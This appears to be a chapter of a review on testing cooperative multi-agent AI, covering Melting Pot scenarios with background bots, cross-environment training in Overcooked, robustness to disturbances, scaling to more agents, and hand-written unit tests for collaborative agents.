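Defectors do best as visitors, when there are many cooperators to exploit, and worst when everybody defects.

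Visitor mode can also test whether agents adopt a convention that they would not have chosen. In one scenario from *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), 16 players share a field of 348 berry plants in three colours. Players can recolour unripe berries, and each colour ripens faster the more of it there is. A player gets 2 points for a berry in its favourite colour and 1 for any other. The four focal agents prefer red, but the twelve background agents habitually plant green. Berries ripen three times as fast on an all-green field as on an evenly mixed one, where a berry is worth 4/3 points on average to a focal agent. If the harvest is shared equally, a focal agent therefore earns 2.25 times as much on the green field, so it does better to help the majority than to keep planting red.

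### How designers make the background agents

Leibo and colleagues create the background agents, which they call bots, mainly by reinforcement learning, so a designer does not have to write out every move. The designer decides how a bot should behave and then specifies a reward that produces this behaviour. That reward can depend on events inside the simulation, such as one player zapping another, while focal agents have to learn from images and their ordinary reward.

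When a behaviour is too complex to teach with a single reward, the designer trains a bot to perform several simple skills and writes a short program that switches between them when certain events occur. One such bot plays Clean Up, a game in which berries grow only if somebody cleans a river. The bot cleans only if other players are cleaning.

The bots must also play with focal agents that do not exist yet, so the designers train them alongside agents that are likely to resemble future ones. For a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players walk around and collect the three items, they trained a specialist in each item together with "free" bots that pursued the game's ordinary reward. They then watched each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with familiar and unfamiliar bots and rejected those that did not behave as intended. This check confirms that a bot does what its designer wanted,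 but not that people or another developer's agents behave the same way.

### The baseline results of 2021

The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: A3C, a well-established general method; V-MPO, a newer one; and OPRE, designed for multi-agent games. In each substrate, every agent trained for a billion steps. They also trained a "prosocial" version of each algorithm, in which agents received the group's average reward instead of their own.

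For comparison, the researchers added an agent that moved at random and "exploiters", each trained directly on one test scenario. They rescaled the returns in each scenario so that the worst agent got 0 and the best got 1. A score of 1 therefore means only that no other agent in the comparison did better. In Clean Up, for example, even the exploiters did badly, because each pursued its own return in a game that requires cooperation.

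V-MPO had the highest average score, followed by OPRE and A3C, but the three were about equal in mixed-motive games. Each algorithm was trained only once per substrate, so small differences between them are weak evidence that one is better. The comparison between ordinary and prosocial agents is more informative. In the Stag Hunt, prosocial OPRE and A3C agents did about as well in training as the ordinary versions, but in the test scenarios they scored closer to the random agent. Defectors could exploit them because they had trained only with other cooperators.

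The prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones on average across all substrates, but in Clean Up only prosocial agents learned to play significantly better than random. Cleaning the river takes time away from eating, and the resulting berries go to everyone, so a selfish learner has little reason to start. Leibo and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation.

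The universalization scenarios, in which copies of one agent fill every slot, revealed a different weakness. In Metabolic Cycles, a game where players carry molecules to keep two chemical cycles running, OPRE agents did well in training and in the other scenarios but poorly when playing only with copies of themselves. Some had become specialists that relied on others to do the remaining work.

In the kitchen games, none of the algorithms beat random play even in training, so a low test score there shows mainly that the agents had not learned the task, rather than that they could not deal with strangers.

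### Effects on the background agents

The focal per-capita return leaves out what happens to everyone else. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors who enter a tit-for-tat population and make up a tenth of it earn 6.8 each, while the average return of the original players falls from 10 to 9.4. Leibo and colleagues therefore also score the background agents, by their average return and by the equality of their incomes. With $b$ background agents, and with negative returns counted as zero, the equality measure is

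$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b} |r_i - r_j|}{2b\sum_{i=1}^{b} r_i}$$

$Q$ is 1 when all the returns are equal and falls to its minimum of $1/b$, which is close to 0 in a large group, when one agent gets everything. Suppose that four background agents earn 5 each before the newcomers arrive and 10, 10, 5 and 5 afterwards. Their average return rises from 5 to 7.5, but $Q$ falls from 1 to 0.83.

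The 2021 results were similar for Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Prosocial focal agents greatly raised the background agents' average return but made their returns slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues suggest that some background agents found a cooperator to exploit and others did not. In most other games, prosocial agents raised the background agents' returns without reducing equality. The exceptions were the kitchen and chemistry games, where prosocial agents had not learned their part of the work and so made poor partners.

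These results exclude resident mode, in which the focal agents outnumber the background agents. Leibo and colleagues left it out because it has too few background agents for a reliable average. But a fleet of self-driving cars may harm the remaining drivers most when it dominates the road, so assessing such a fleet would require many more resident-mode episodes.

### Melting Pot 2.0

The 2022 release grew to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues also added roles, which let players in the same game have different abilities, information or preferences. Developers can train an agent for each role, but they do not know which combination of roles a test will use.

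The new baselines show how much such rankings depend on engineering details. With three training runs per substrate, A3C (which Agapiou and colleagues renamed ACB) ranked first on average, followed by V-MPO and OPRE, so the 2021 winner lost its lead. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is a component that rescales the learning signal when rewards vary greatly in size. V-MPO already had this component in 2021, and A3C gained it later.

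Prosocial agents still did worse on average, but they now did best in several substrates, including versions of the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Training on the group's reward therefore does not always make agents vulnerable to defectors.

Two other results show why evaluators should check agents' behaviour as well as their scores. In one kitchen scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it mostly stayed out of the way of competent bots, while the trained agents interfered with them. In Coins, where players lose points when others pick up coins of their colour, the trained agents' scaled scores looked excellent because the random agent had done so badly, but none of the trained agents had learned to cooperate.

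### Training for more kinds of co-players

An agent can adapt to a background population only if training has prepared it for similar behaviour. *Bidirectional Distillation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes co-players whose behaviour resembles something in the agents' training history from co-players whose behaviour does not. For instance, agents that learned to give way to one another in Chicken may never have met a partner who insists on going first. Training agents with stored older versions of themselves helps only with behaviour that already occurred in training.

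The BiDist method replaces a random part of the group with stand-ins during training. A separate network controls the stand-ins, and its updates alternate between imitating the learning agents and pushing its choices away from theirs. The second kind of update can make the stand-ins prefer a different action, not just act more randomly.

Feng and colleagues compared six methods on five Melting Pot substrates with five scenarios each. BiDist had the highest score in 22 of the 25 scenarios. Scores were scaled between the worst and best of the six methods, so BiDist's many scores of 1.00 do not mean that it solved the scenarios. RPM, the strongest method based on stored policies, had mixed results. In a game where players must agree on a colour, it averaged 0.74, compared with 0.50 for ordinary training. In Coop Mining, where players can mine iron alone or more valuable gold together, RPM averaged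 0.18 and ordinary training 0.46.

A varied group of training partners can also affect whether agents cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents that learned the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners came to cooperate, whereas agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection. The paper's explanation is that agents in the mixed group have to work out during play who their opponent is, which teaches them to adapt within an episode. An opponent can then extort them by rewarding concessions. When two agents that have both learned to extort meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

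### Working out the strangers' strategy during play

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, made this kind of inference explicit in an agent built on the language model GPT-4. The agent writes down hypotheses about another player's strategy, such as "always plays rock", and uses each one to predict the player's next move. A hypothesis gains value when its prediction is right and loses value when it is wrong:

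$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V), \qquad r = 1 \text{ or } -1$$

The agent relies on a hypothesis once its value reaches 0.7. Starting from 0, this takes four correct predictions in a row.

Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 Melting Pot scenarios from four substrates, with five episodes for each. In a divided kitchen, it did better than all the comparison agents in every scenario. One comparison agent, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play, did moderately well with a skilled partner but very badly with an unhelpful one. Cross and colleagues attribute this to the fixed division of labour it had learned in training.

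In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the language-model agent sometimes defected against partners that began by defecting, then returned to cooperation once they changed their behaviour. OPRE still had the highest overall reward in that game, probably in part because it collected items more efficiently, while the language-model agent often walked past nearby items to fetch distant ones. Another reason is that a simple strategy such as tit-for-tat earns a lot in this game without identifying the partner. A high score in such a scenario therefore does not prove that an agent has understood the strangers, and a low score may only reflect poor navigation. The language-model agent was given the game's rules in its instructions, whereas the trained agents had to discover them.

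### One cooperator among other models

The composition of a group still matters for more recent language models. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes variants of two Melting Pot games. In one, apples grow only if players clean a river with tools whose effects they must discover. In the other, apples in an orchard regrow only if enough neighbouring apples remain. Five agents play five trials under the same hidden rules and keep notes from one trial to the next. Unlike in a Melting Pot test, all the agents adapt, and they can learn about one another between trials.

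When each group consisted of five copies of one model, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest returns in both games. Guo and colleagues then grouped it with four other models. In the river game, it kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The mixed group collected more apples than any single-model group except the Claude Opus 5.5 group. But Claude Opus 5.5's own return was far lower than with its copies, and the models that cleaned least gained most. This would look like a failure from the focal score alone, while the background return would show the benefit to the others.

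In the orchard, restraint failed. The mixed group stripped the trees as quickly as groups of the other models did, and Claude Opus 5.5 earned no more than the rest. It wrote in one of its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others", and stopped leaving apples to regrow. The results differed between the games because one agent can clean enough of a river for everybody, but it cannot stop four others from eating the apples it leaves. The experiment used only three random configurations per game, so the size of these effects is uncertain. It also does not show how many cooperators an orchard would need, but varying the mix, as in the tit-for-tat calculation, could answer that.

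### Can hand-designed bots stand in for strangers?

The main objection to tests like Melting Pot is that their bots can display only behaviours that somebody has thought of. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* extends resident and visitor modes to language-model agents, and its test populations have the same limitation. Its designers chose strategies such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation because they seemed common in human behaviour. An agent could do well with all of these and still fail with a partner whose behaviour nobody anticipated.

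The objection that the set of bots is too narrow applies more to high scores than to low ones. If a simple defecting bot can exploit an agent, the agent has a real weakness, even if the set is narrow. A high score shows only that the agent does well with strangers who resemble the bots.

*Beyond the high score* (2025) offers a partial check on coverage by recording which of 16 social demands each of the 51 held-out scenarios in the 2023 Melting Pot contest makes on an agent. This record can show that a listed demand is rare or missing in the scenarios, but it can't reveal a demand that isn't on the list, so the problem of anticipating demands passes from the bots' designers to whoever wrote the list.

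Testing with people is costly, and other sources of test partners also have drawbacks. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) reviews the partners that researchers commonly use in Overcooked and finds that random agents are not skilled or varied enough to represent the partners an agent will meet once deployed.

Leibo and colleagues reply that the bots can improve along with the agents, because each advance in learning algorithms makes it possible to train better bots for new scenarios. Google DeepMind (2021) announced the suite with a promise to extend it in the coming years, and the 2022 release more than tripled the number of scenarios.

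Renewing the bots is therefore feasible, but it does not fully answer the objection. A better algorithm makes a bot more skilled at the behaviour its designer specified, but does not give the designer new ideas about how strangers might behave. Researchers also have a reason to keep the existing tests, because scores obtained with new bots cannot be compared with old ones. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, October 2026) still used three official bots to test agents in a two-player version of Coop Mining. Its method scored 213.5, clearly ahead of two rivals at 171.3 and 153.1, but with only three partners.

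For another game, about making burritos, Yang and colleagues relied less on a designer's choices. They produced 24 candidate partners for each kitchen layout and kept the set of 12 with the most varied behaviour. The selected partners can only be as varied as the candidates, but this method avoids testing with 12 nearly identical partners.

Language models can now supply some of the ideas too. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a system that takes a description of a behaviour, such as betrayal, and creates games and opponents meant to provoke it. Human reviewers judged fully scripted opponents realistic in only 13 of 30 episodes, compared with 29 of 30 when a script controlled only the crucial moves and a language model did the rest. This suggests that scripted bots may be poor imitations even of behaviour their designers foresaw. But realistic opponents don't necessarily cover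 the range of behaviour an agent might meet, and a person still has to name the behaviour to provoke. Gu and colleagues also left Melting Pot out of their collection of games because language models would have to process too much text and too many images to play it.

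## Changing the task, the surroundings and the number of agents

Melting Pot keeps the substrate fixed and changes the agents in it, but researchers can also do the reverse. They can move the objects or goals, start the agents in random places, or alter the dynamics, for example by changing the mass of an object that a robot hand has to lift. They can also add errors to what the agents observe, replace some of their actions, or add or remove teammates. A controlled test changes one of these things at a time, by a known amount, and keeps the task possible.

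The last condition takes some care. If a program scatters objects at random in an Overcooked kitchen, the only pot may end up where neither cook can reach it, and then every team scores 0. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, avoid this with a generator that works in five steps:

1. It takes the walls of one of the five kitchens that most Overcooked studies use and removes everything else.
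2. It puts an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving counter where a cook can reach them, and then adds more of these objects along the remaining free walls.
3. It places the two cooks at random, one on each side if a counter divides the kitchen.
4. It turns the kitchen by 90 degrees half the time.
5. It discards the result if the objects are in the same places as in a kitchen reserved for testing.

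The generator can produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens. The fifth step keeps the test kitchens out of training, but training still includes kitchens with the same walls. Testing agents in the test kitchens therefore shows whether they can cope with rearranged objects, and gives weaker evidence about whether they can cope with rooms of a different shape.

### Separating partners from surroundings

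Suppose a household robot scores 100 in its own kitchen with its usual partner and 40 in another kitchen with another person. Three very different robots could produce this result:

| | Usual partner, usual kitchen | New partner, usual kitchen | Usual partner, new kitchen | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Robot B | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Robot C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 |

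Robot A depends on a private convention with its partner, and Robot B has memorized its kitchen. Robot C can handle a new partner or a new kitchen but not both at once, perhaps because it needs a familiar kitchen to learn a new partner's habits and a familiar partner to find its way around a new kitchen. If a test compares only the original setup with one where both the partner and the kitchen are new, all three robots get the same results. Yet Robot A needs practice with other partners, Robot B needs practice in other kitchens, and Robot C needs practice with both changes together.

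The remedy is a two-by-two design, which crosses familiar and new partners with familiar and new environments. Write $U_{pe}$ for the average score, where $p$ is 1 if the partner is new and $e$ is 1 if the environment is new. Then

$$\text{partner loss} = U_{00} - U_{10}, \qquad \text{environment loss} = U_{00} - U_{01},$$

$$\text{extra loss from the combination} = (U_{10} + U_{01} - U_{00}) - U_{11}$$

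For Robot C, the first two losses are 0 and the third loss is $(100 + 100 - 100) - 40 = 60$. For Robots A and B, the third loss is 0.

Even with all four scores, researchers can easily misread a low score in the new kitchen. The kitchen may be harder for everybody, so they need a comparison score from agents that trained there. The familiar partner also has to be competent in the new kitchen. In self-play, that partner is a copy of the agent and knows the new kitchen no better, so either could be the cause of a low score. Pairing the agent with a partner that has practised in both kitchens avoids this problem.

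### Training one pair across many layouts

The method of Jha and colleagues, Cross-environment Cooperation (CEC), trains a single policy in self-play but changes the environment from episode to episode. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the distribution of environments, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\left[U(\pi, \pi; m)\right]$$

Like ordinary self-play, this objective has no term for how well an agent works with unfamiliar partners. The surprising claim is that training in varied surroundings still prepares the agent for new partners.

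A small game shows how varying the task could lead separate training runs to the same convention. Two agents, red and blue, start on opposite sides of a grid and earn 3 points a step while they stand on different green squares. Each agent loses 1 point every step. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents, so "red goes up, blue goes down" and its reverse are equally good conventions. In the varied version, the starting points and green squares move from episode to episode, so "red goes up" fails whenever both squares are below red. One way of assigning the squares also usually gives shorter paths than the other, so agents trained in separate runs have a common reason to choose it.

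With new partners, CEC agents scored 0.931 on the fixed layout, which the researchers had kept out of training. An ideal player would score 0.955 out of a maximum of 1, because it loses points for three steps on the way and then gains 2 points in each of the remaining 97 steps. Without a memory of the episode so far, the agents did not reach a positive score in 300 million steps of training.

In a harder version, the agents could meet the goal on either of two pairs of squares, green or pink, which gave four equally good outcomes on the fixed layout. Jha and colleagues compared CEC with ordinary self-play and with fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play partners saved at different stages of learning. The scores with new partners were:

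| Training | Fixed layout | Random layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play on the fixed layout | 0.083 | 0.004 |
| Fictitious co-play on the fixed layout | 0.251 | 0.005 |
| CEC on random layouts | 0.404 | 0.446 |

CEC did best in both columns, even though only its rivals had trained on the fixed layout. But its scores were less than half those in the simpler game, so training on varied layouts does not remove every difficulty of working with unfamiliar partners.

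In Overcooked, every method trained for 3 billion steps with six random seeds. The other methods trained separately in each of the five standard kitchens, while CEC never trained in any of them. CEC still averaged 131 in cross-play in those kitchens, more than any other method tested. One of these was E3T, which adds randomness to the training partner's moves and learns to predict what the partner will do.

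Jha and colleagues then generated 100 more kitchens that no agent had seen. Fictitious co-play and E3T scored 0 in these. Their partners were also new, but the same agents had earned points with new partners in the kitchens they had trained in, so the new kitchens caused the zero scores. The researchers suggest that such agents learn sequences like "move to the third cell from the left" rather than the structure of the task.

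Extra training in one kitchen can bring this problem back. After CEC agents trained for another 100 million steps in a single kitchen, their cross-play improved there but they did worse than before in the 100 generated kitchens.

The researchers also had 80 people play in two of the standard kitchens, 40 in each. With people, CEC agents scored higher than fictitious co-play agents but lower than E3T agents. The comparison favoured E3T, because only the partner was new to it, whereas both the partner and the kitchen were new to CEC. Participants still rated CEC agents the most adaptable and least frustrating, and these agents collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues note that an agent can lower the score by getting out of a person's way or by adapting to someone who plays badly.

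### Varying the partners as well

Jha and colleagues varied partners and surroundings together by combining CEC with E3T's random partner moves, and the average in the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They think noisy partners in ever-changing kitchens made learning too hard for a network of that size in the time available.

Zhang and colleagues later made the combination work with a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). It first trains six partners by self-play across many generated environments and saves an early, middle and late version of each. It then freezes these partners and trains a new agent with them, again across many environments. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner is about to do. Without this prediction task, cross-play scores were clearly lower.

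The foraging game has two goals, and its two agents earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. The two-by-two design introduced new goal locations and new partners, separately and together. All the methods did well when neither had changed. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved. CEC did well when the goals moved but lost points with new partners. When both changed, it scored about half as much as CECP.

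This result limits the claim that varied surroundings prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. In the foraging game, "go to the upper goal" and "go to the lower goal" both work in almost any layout, so moving the goals does not push separate training runs towards the same rule. Varying the layout can only remove conventions that depend on a particular layout. Conventions also survived in Overcooked. In one ring-shaped kitchen, Zhang and colleagues found that some CEC agents carrying an onion preferred to leave a certain corner clockwise, while others preferred to leave it anticlockwise.

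CECP agents had the highest average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens, and they also outscored CEC in 100 others. Then 73 people each played one game with each of six kinds of agent, in one of two kitchens. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five, and participants found it more adaptable and less frustrating. E3T, which had outscored CEC with people in the earlier study, was not among the six.

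Part of CECP's advantage seems to come from working out how skilled a partner is. The researchers could predict a partner's stage of training from the agent's internal activity, and more accurately as the game went on. The agent adjusted its choices to the partner's skill. In one situation, it held an onion while one pot already contained two onions and a nearer pot contained one. It tended to use the nearer pot when its partner was skilled, leaving the other pot to the partner. With a beginner, it tended to walk to the fuller pot so that at least one soup would start cooking.

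Greater variety among the partners is a less likely explanation. On a scale where 0 means all partners choose their actions alike, CECP's partner population averaged 0.30 and CoMeDi's 0.43, yet CoMeDi's agents did worse. A drawback of CECP is that it needs about seven times as much training experience as a single CEC agent, because its six partners and the final agent each train for 3 billion steps.

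### Holding up under a disturbance and recovering from it

A kitchen with a new layout stays the same throughout the game. Other changes come and go, such as a faulty sensor or a gust of wind. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separate two abilities that earlier work often confused. Robustness is how well a team performs while a disturbance continues. Resilience is how well it performs afterwards, starting from the state in which the disturbance left it. For a disturbance $u$ drawn from a set of possible ones,

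$$\text{robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{u}\left[U(\pi; M_u)\right], \qquad \text{resilience} = \mathbb{E}_{u}\left[U(\pi; M, s^0 = s_u)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the whole team's policy, $M_u$ is the game with the disturbance running, $M$ is the undisturbed game, and $s_u$ is the state the disturbance leads to.

A team can have one ability without the other. In one simulation, two drones had to fly to separate goals while small errors distorted everything they observed. They came near their goals but could not hold their positions. Once the errors stopped, they recovered and reached the goals. In another simulation, two drones still reached a shared goal when the researchers added more and larger obstacles. But when they restarted close to the goal, without the extra obstacles, one drone accelerated too hard and overshot, and both then struggled to settle. In training, they had usually approached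 from farther away.

Li and colleagues tested 13 disturbances:

| What they disturbed | How | Which agents | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise, the most misleading error at each step, or errors that a learning program chose | All agents slightly, or one agent more strongly | 6 |
| Actions | Random actions, the worst action at each step, or actions that a learning program chose | All agents slightly, or one agent more strongly | 6 |
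| Environment | Randomly drawn settings, such as mass or speed, with the worst of 50 runs counting | All agents | 1 |

The environmental settings also include some of the rewards, such as the collision penalty, so a lower return in that row does not always mean that the agents behaved worse.

The 18 tasks involved pairs of robot hands, drone swarms, traffic and voltage control in power grids. For each task, the researchers varied the training settings one at a time, which gave 34 versions with five random seeds each. Every trained team took 27 tests: one without a disturbance, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience. This makes $18 \times 34 \times 5 \times 27 = 82{,}620$ experiments on 3,060 trained teams.

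Teams that did well without disturbances also tended to do well under mild ones. This link weakened steadily as the disturbances became more damaging, so a high score in ordinary conditions is weak evidence that a team will do well under severe disturbances.

Robustness to one kind of disturbance was also a poor predictor of robustness to another. Teams that held up well against one type of observation error tended to hold up against other observation errors, but did so much less reliably when their actions were disturbed or the environment changed. A team that tolerated small errors by all its members could fail when one member made large errors. The same patterns held for resilience.

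Li and colleagues call the different kinds of disturbance "uncorrelated", which goes further than their evidence. Their statistical tests show that correlations are lower between kinds than within a kind, so there may still be some carry-over between kinds. The comparisons also overlap, since each disturbance appears in many pairs, as each seed does in a cross-play matrix. The difference between disturbing one agent and disturbing all of them was less clear-cut than the difference between kinds, so it is more doubtful. It still makes sense to test observations, actions and the environment separately, and to disturb single agents as well as the whole team.

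Among the training methods, MADDPG, which adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training, held up better when the test disturbed actions, while two relatives of PPO did better when it disturbed observations. In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single training setting mattered more than changing the algorithm. On average, the best combination of settings for each task raised ordinary performance by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. But the researchers chose these combinations using the same disturbances they used to measure the gains. Since robustness carries over poorly, the gains may be smaller for other disturbances.

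### Losing teammates

A team may also lose members, or receive replacements with different software. *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing three situations separately. In the first, all the agents trained together. In the second, half the agents come from a different training process but still work towards the team's success. In the third, a chosen share of the team are antagonists, which try to lower the team's reward and represent failures. Every training method faces the same replacements, so the methods can be compared fairly.

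When some agents fail, the team's total would fall even if the rest coordinated perfectly, because fewer agents are working. Phan and colleagues therefore adjust the score for the number of productive agents. Suppose eight warehouse robots deliver 80 parcels an hour, and after four fail, the other four deliver 36. The total has fallen by 55%, but each working robot now delivers 9 parcels instead of 10. Most of the loss comes from having fewer robots, and poorer coordination explains at most the 10% drop per robot. This adjustment makes less sense for jobs that need a minimum number of workers. If every parcel takes two robots to lift, a single remaining robot delivers nothing, however well it coordinates.

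Their training method also varies the number of failures by repeatedly choosing a random share of the team to act as antagonists, from none to almost all. It alternates between training the productive agents and training the antagonists. In two cooperative tasks, teams trained this way had better worst-case results than teams trained with existing methods.

However, an antagonist is more disruptive than a typical fault, because a broken robot usually stops or acts erratically rather than deliberately obstructing the others. A team could learn to defend itself against antagonists and still wait at a doorway for a teammate that has stopped moving. A test of lost teammates should therefore include agents that stop working as well as agents that do harm.

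### More agents in the same space

The first problem with adding agents is that a network built to take the positions of two teammates has no input for a third. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph neural network, which can combine information from any number of neighbours. In its two-level system, a learned policy gives each robot a nearby waypoint every eight steps, and a fixed controller steers the robot towards it while correcting any movement that would bring the robot too close to something else.

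Guo and colleagues trained teams of three robots, with three obstacles in the flat environments and six in the three-dimensional ones. They then tested the same policies with up to 21 robots or obstacles on maps of the same size. The other methods, which had to learn to avoid collisions, became less safe as the number of robots grew. The two-level system kept nearly all its robots free of collisions, and in most environments more of them reached their goals than with the other methods.

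This success is only partly evidence that a learned coordination rule survives in a larger group, because most of the safety comes from the fixed controller. The researchers separated the two parts in tests with the original team size:

| | Free of collisions | Free of collisions and at a goal |
|---|---|---|
| *Robots share out the goals among themselves* | | |
| Steering straight for a goal | 32% | 32% |
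| With the fixed controller | 98% | 49% |
| With the controller and the learned policy | 99.8% | 87% |
| *Each robot has its own assigned goal* | | |
| Steering straight for the goal | 62% | 60% |
| With the fixed controller | 99% | 71% |
| With the controller and the learned policy | 99.7% | 72% |

The controller prevents most collisions in both tasks. The learned policy raises the success rate by 38 percentage points when the robots have to decide which of them goes where, but by only 1 point when each already has a goal. Measuring safety alone would not show this contribution, and robots that never move would get a perfect score.

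Crowding can make a rule fail even if every agent follows it as before. Suppose each robot waits whenever another is within its stopping distance, and each of the others is that close 10% of the time. In a group of three, a robot has a clear path $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the time. With 21 robots on the same floor, that falls to $0.9^{20} = 12\%$, so a rule that slowed the small group slightly now stops most movement. The calculation treats the robots' positions as independent, which overstates how often paths are clear, because waiting robots stay near one another and block more paths.

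The fixed controller is limited in a similar way. Each robot accounts for only its three nearest neighbours or obstacles. On a flat map, it can also accelerate in only two dimensions, so it can guarantee at most two distance limits at once. A robot with others closing in from three sides has to compromise. Guo and colleagues list both restrictions among the causes of the remaining violations, which affected fewer than 2% of robots in their main tests.

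Because the map stayed the same size, these tests changed both the number of robots and the space for each. Another two-by-two design could separate the two effects. Putting 21 robots on a map with seven times the area would give them the same density as three robots on the original map, and putting three robots on a map with a seventh of the area would make them as crowded as 21 on the original. If a rule fails only on crowded maps, the robots need more room or a better way to queue. If it also fails on the large map, the number of robots is a problem too, perhaps because they cannot divide 21 goals among themselves.

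### Selecting hard environments and partners automatically

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to find the combinations of kitchen and partner that an agent most needs to practise, since there are too many for anyone to inspect. The kitchens are 6,000 small, generated Overcooked layouts, and the partners are frozen earlier versions of the agent. For each partner, the program keeps a list of up to 1,000 kitchens where the agent and that partner scored lowest. It favours the partner whose list has the lowest score, then draws a kitchen from that list, with a higher chance for kitchens that have low scores or have not been used recently.

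Earlier methods of this kind come from competitive games and select by regret, which is the difference between the best achievable score and the agent's own. For a kitchen $\theta$ and a partner $\pi'$,

$$\text{regret}(\theta, \pi') = \max_{\pi^*} U(\pi^*, \pi'; \theta) - U(\pi, \pi'; \theta)$$

In principle, this is an attractive measure, because an impossible task has no regret and the program will not waste time on it. In practice, nobody knows the best achievable score, so the program has to estimate regret. The estimate in these experiments depends on how far results exceed the agent's own predictions. A made-up example shows how it can go wrong in a cooperative task:

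| Kitchen and partner | Best possible score | Agent's usual score | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open kitchen, capable partner | 200 | 150, with ups and downs | 50 | Above 0 |
| Narrow kitchen, capable partner | 120 | 0, as expected | 120 | 0 |
| Divided kitchen, partner that never passes anything | 0 | 0, as expected | 0 | 0 |

The agent most needs to practise in the narrow kitchen, where the pair keeps getting in each other's way. But it has learned to predict a score of 0 there, and because its results never exceed that prediction, the estimate of how much it could learn there is also 0. The program therefore chooses the open kitchen, where the agent already does well. Choosing kitchens by low score would select the narrow kitchen, but it would select the impossible one just as often.

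The results of You and colleagues fit this explanation. As training went on, the low-score method's list contained more very hard kitchens, while the regret-based method's list contained more easy ones. In all five test kitchens, agents trained on low-scoring pairs did better with a program that imitated people. When the researchers paired agents from different methods, the two regret-based methods did worse than choosing kitchens at random. In games with 20 people, selecting by low score gave the best results in all but the hardest of the five kitchens.

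You et al. conclude that regret is unsuitable for cooperation because it measures missed opportunities without considering how well the partners work together. Their experiments used only an estimate of regret, so they are stronger evidence against that estimate than against regret itself. True regret would still be difficult to define for a cooperative task. If the partner's policy is fixed, as in the formula, a partner with whom no agent can do well produces little regret, so the program ignores that partner. If the best achievable score also assumes an ideal partner, the agent's regret includes losses caused by its partner's mistakes.

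Selecting by low score can fill the list with pairs that are too hard to learn from, as the researchers acknowledge. Their generator checks that a cook can reach the objects in each kitchen, but this does not guarantee that a particular partner will do its share. The partners are also past versions of one agent, so they cover few styles of play.

The same kind of search could choose tests instead of training tasks, but the results would depend on which agent's failures guide it. Kitchens selected because one agent fails in them will make any other agent with different weaknesses look better than it is. A fairer set would draw on the failures of all the agents being compared, or on those of an agent outside the comparison.

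## Searching for the opponent or partner that does most damage

Tests built around one agent's failures are unfair for comparing several agents, but they help a developer find out how badly that agent can fail. The developer can devise such tests by hand or have a program search for them.

### Unit tests written by hand

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) wrote tests for agents that play Overcooked with people. The tests resemble software unit tests, each of which pairs an unusual input with the output the program should give. They listed unusual situations and kinds of partner, then turned each into starting positions in which a person could easily tell what the agent should do, and set a time limit for doing it. They also watched trained agents and played with them to find weaknesses they had not thought of.

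| What is unusual | Situation | To pass, the agent must |
|---|---|---|
| State of the kitchen | A finished soup is standing on the counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| State of the kitchen | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down |
| Partner | The agent is blocking the partner's path | Move aside |
| Partner | Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put its own object down |
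| Partner, with memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
| Partner, with memory | The partner moves at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

An agent cannot tell from a single moment whether its partner has left the keyboard or is only pausing, so the last two tests are meant to require memory. Each test has several versions, because a learned agent's behaviour can change with details that should not matter, such as where objects lie on the counter. The score is the share of successes over 50 runs.

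None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-designed planning program scored 86% on the tests with unusual kitchens and 95% on the tests with unusual partners, so high scores were possible. It also scored 75% on the memory tests, although it used the past only to notice when it was stuck, and then moved at random. An agent can therefore pass many of the memory tests without working out what kind of partner it has.

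The test scores did not always agree with the average reward, which Knott and colleagues measured with 20 partners kept out of training. When they started training games from positions that had occurred in games between people, the test scores rose, but the average reward stayed the same or fell. A developer looking only at the average reward would have had no reason to keep this change.

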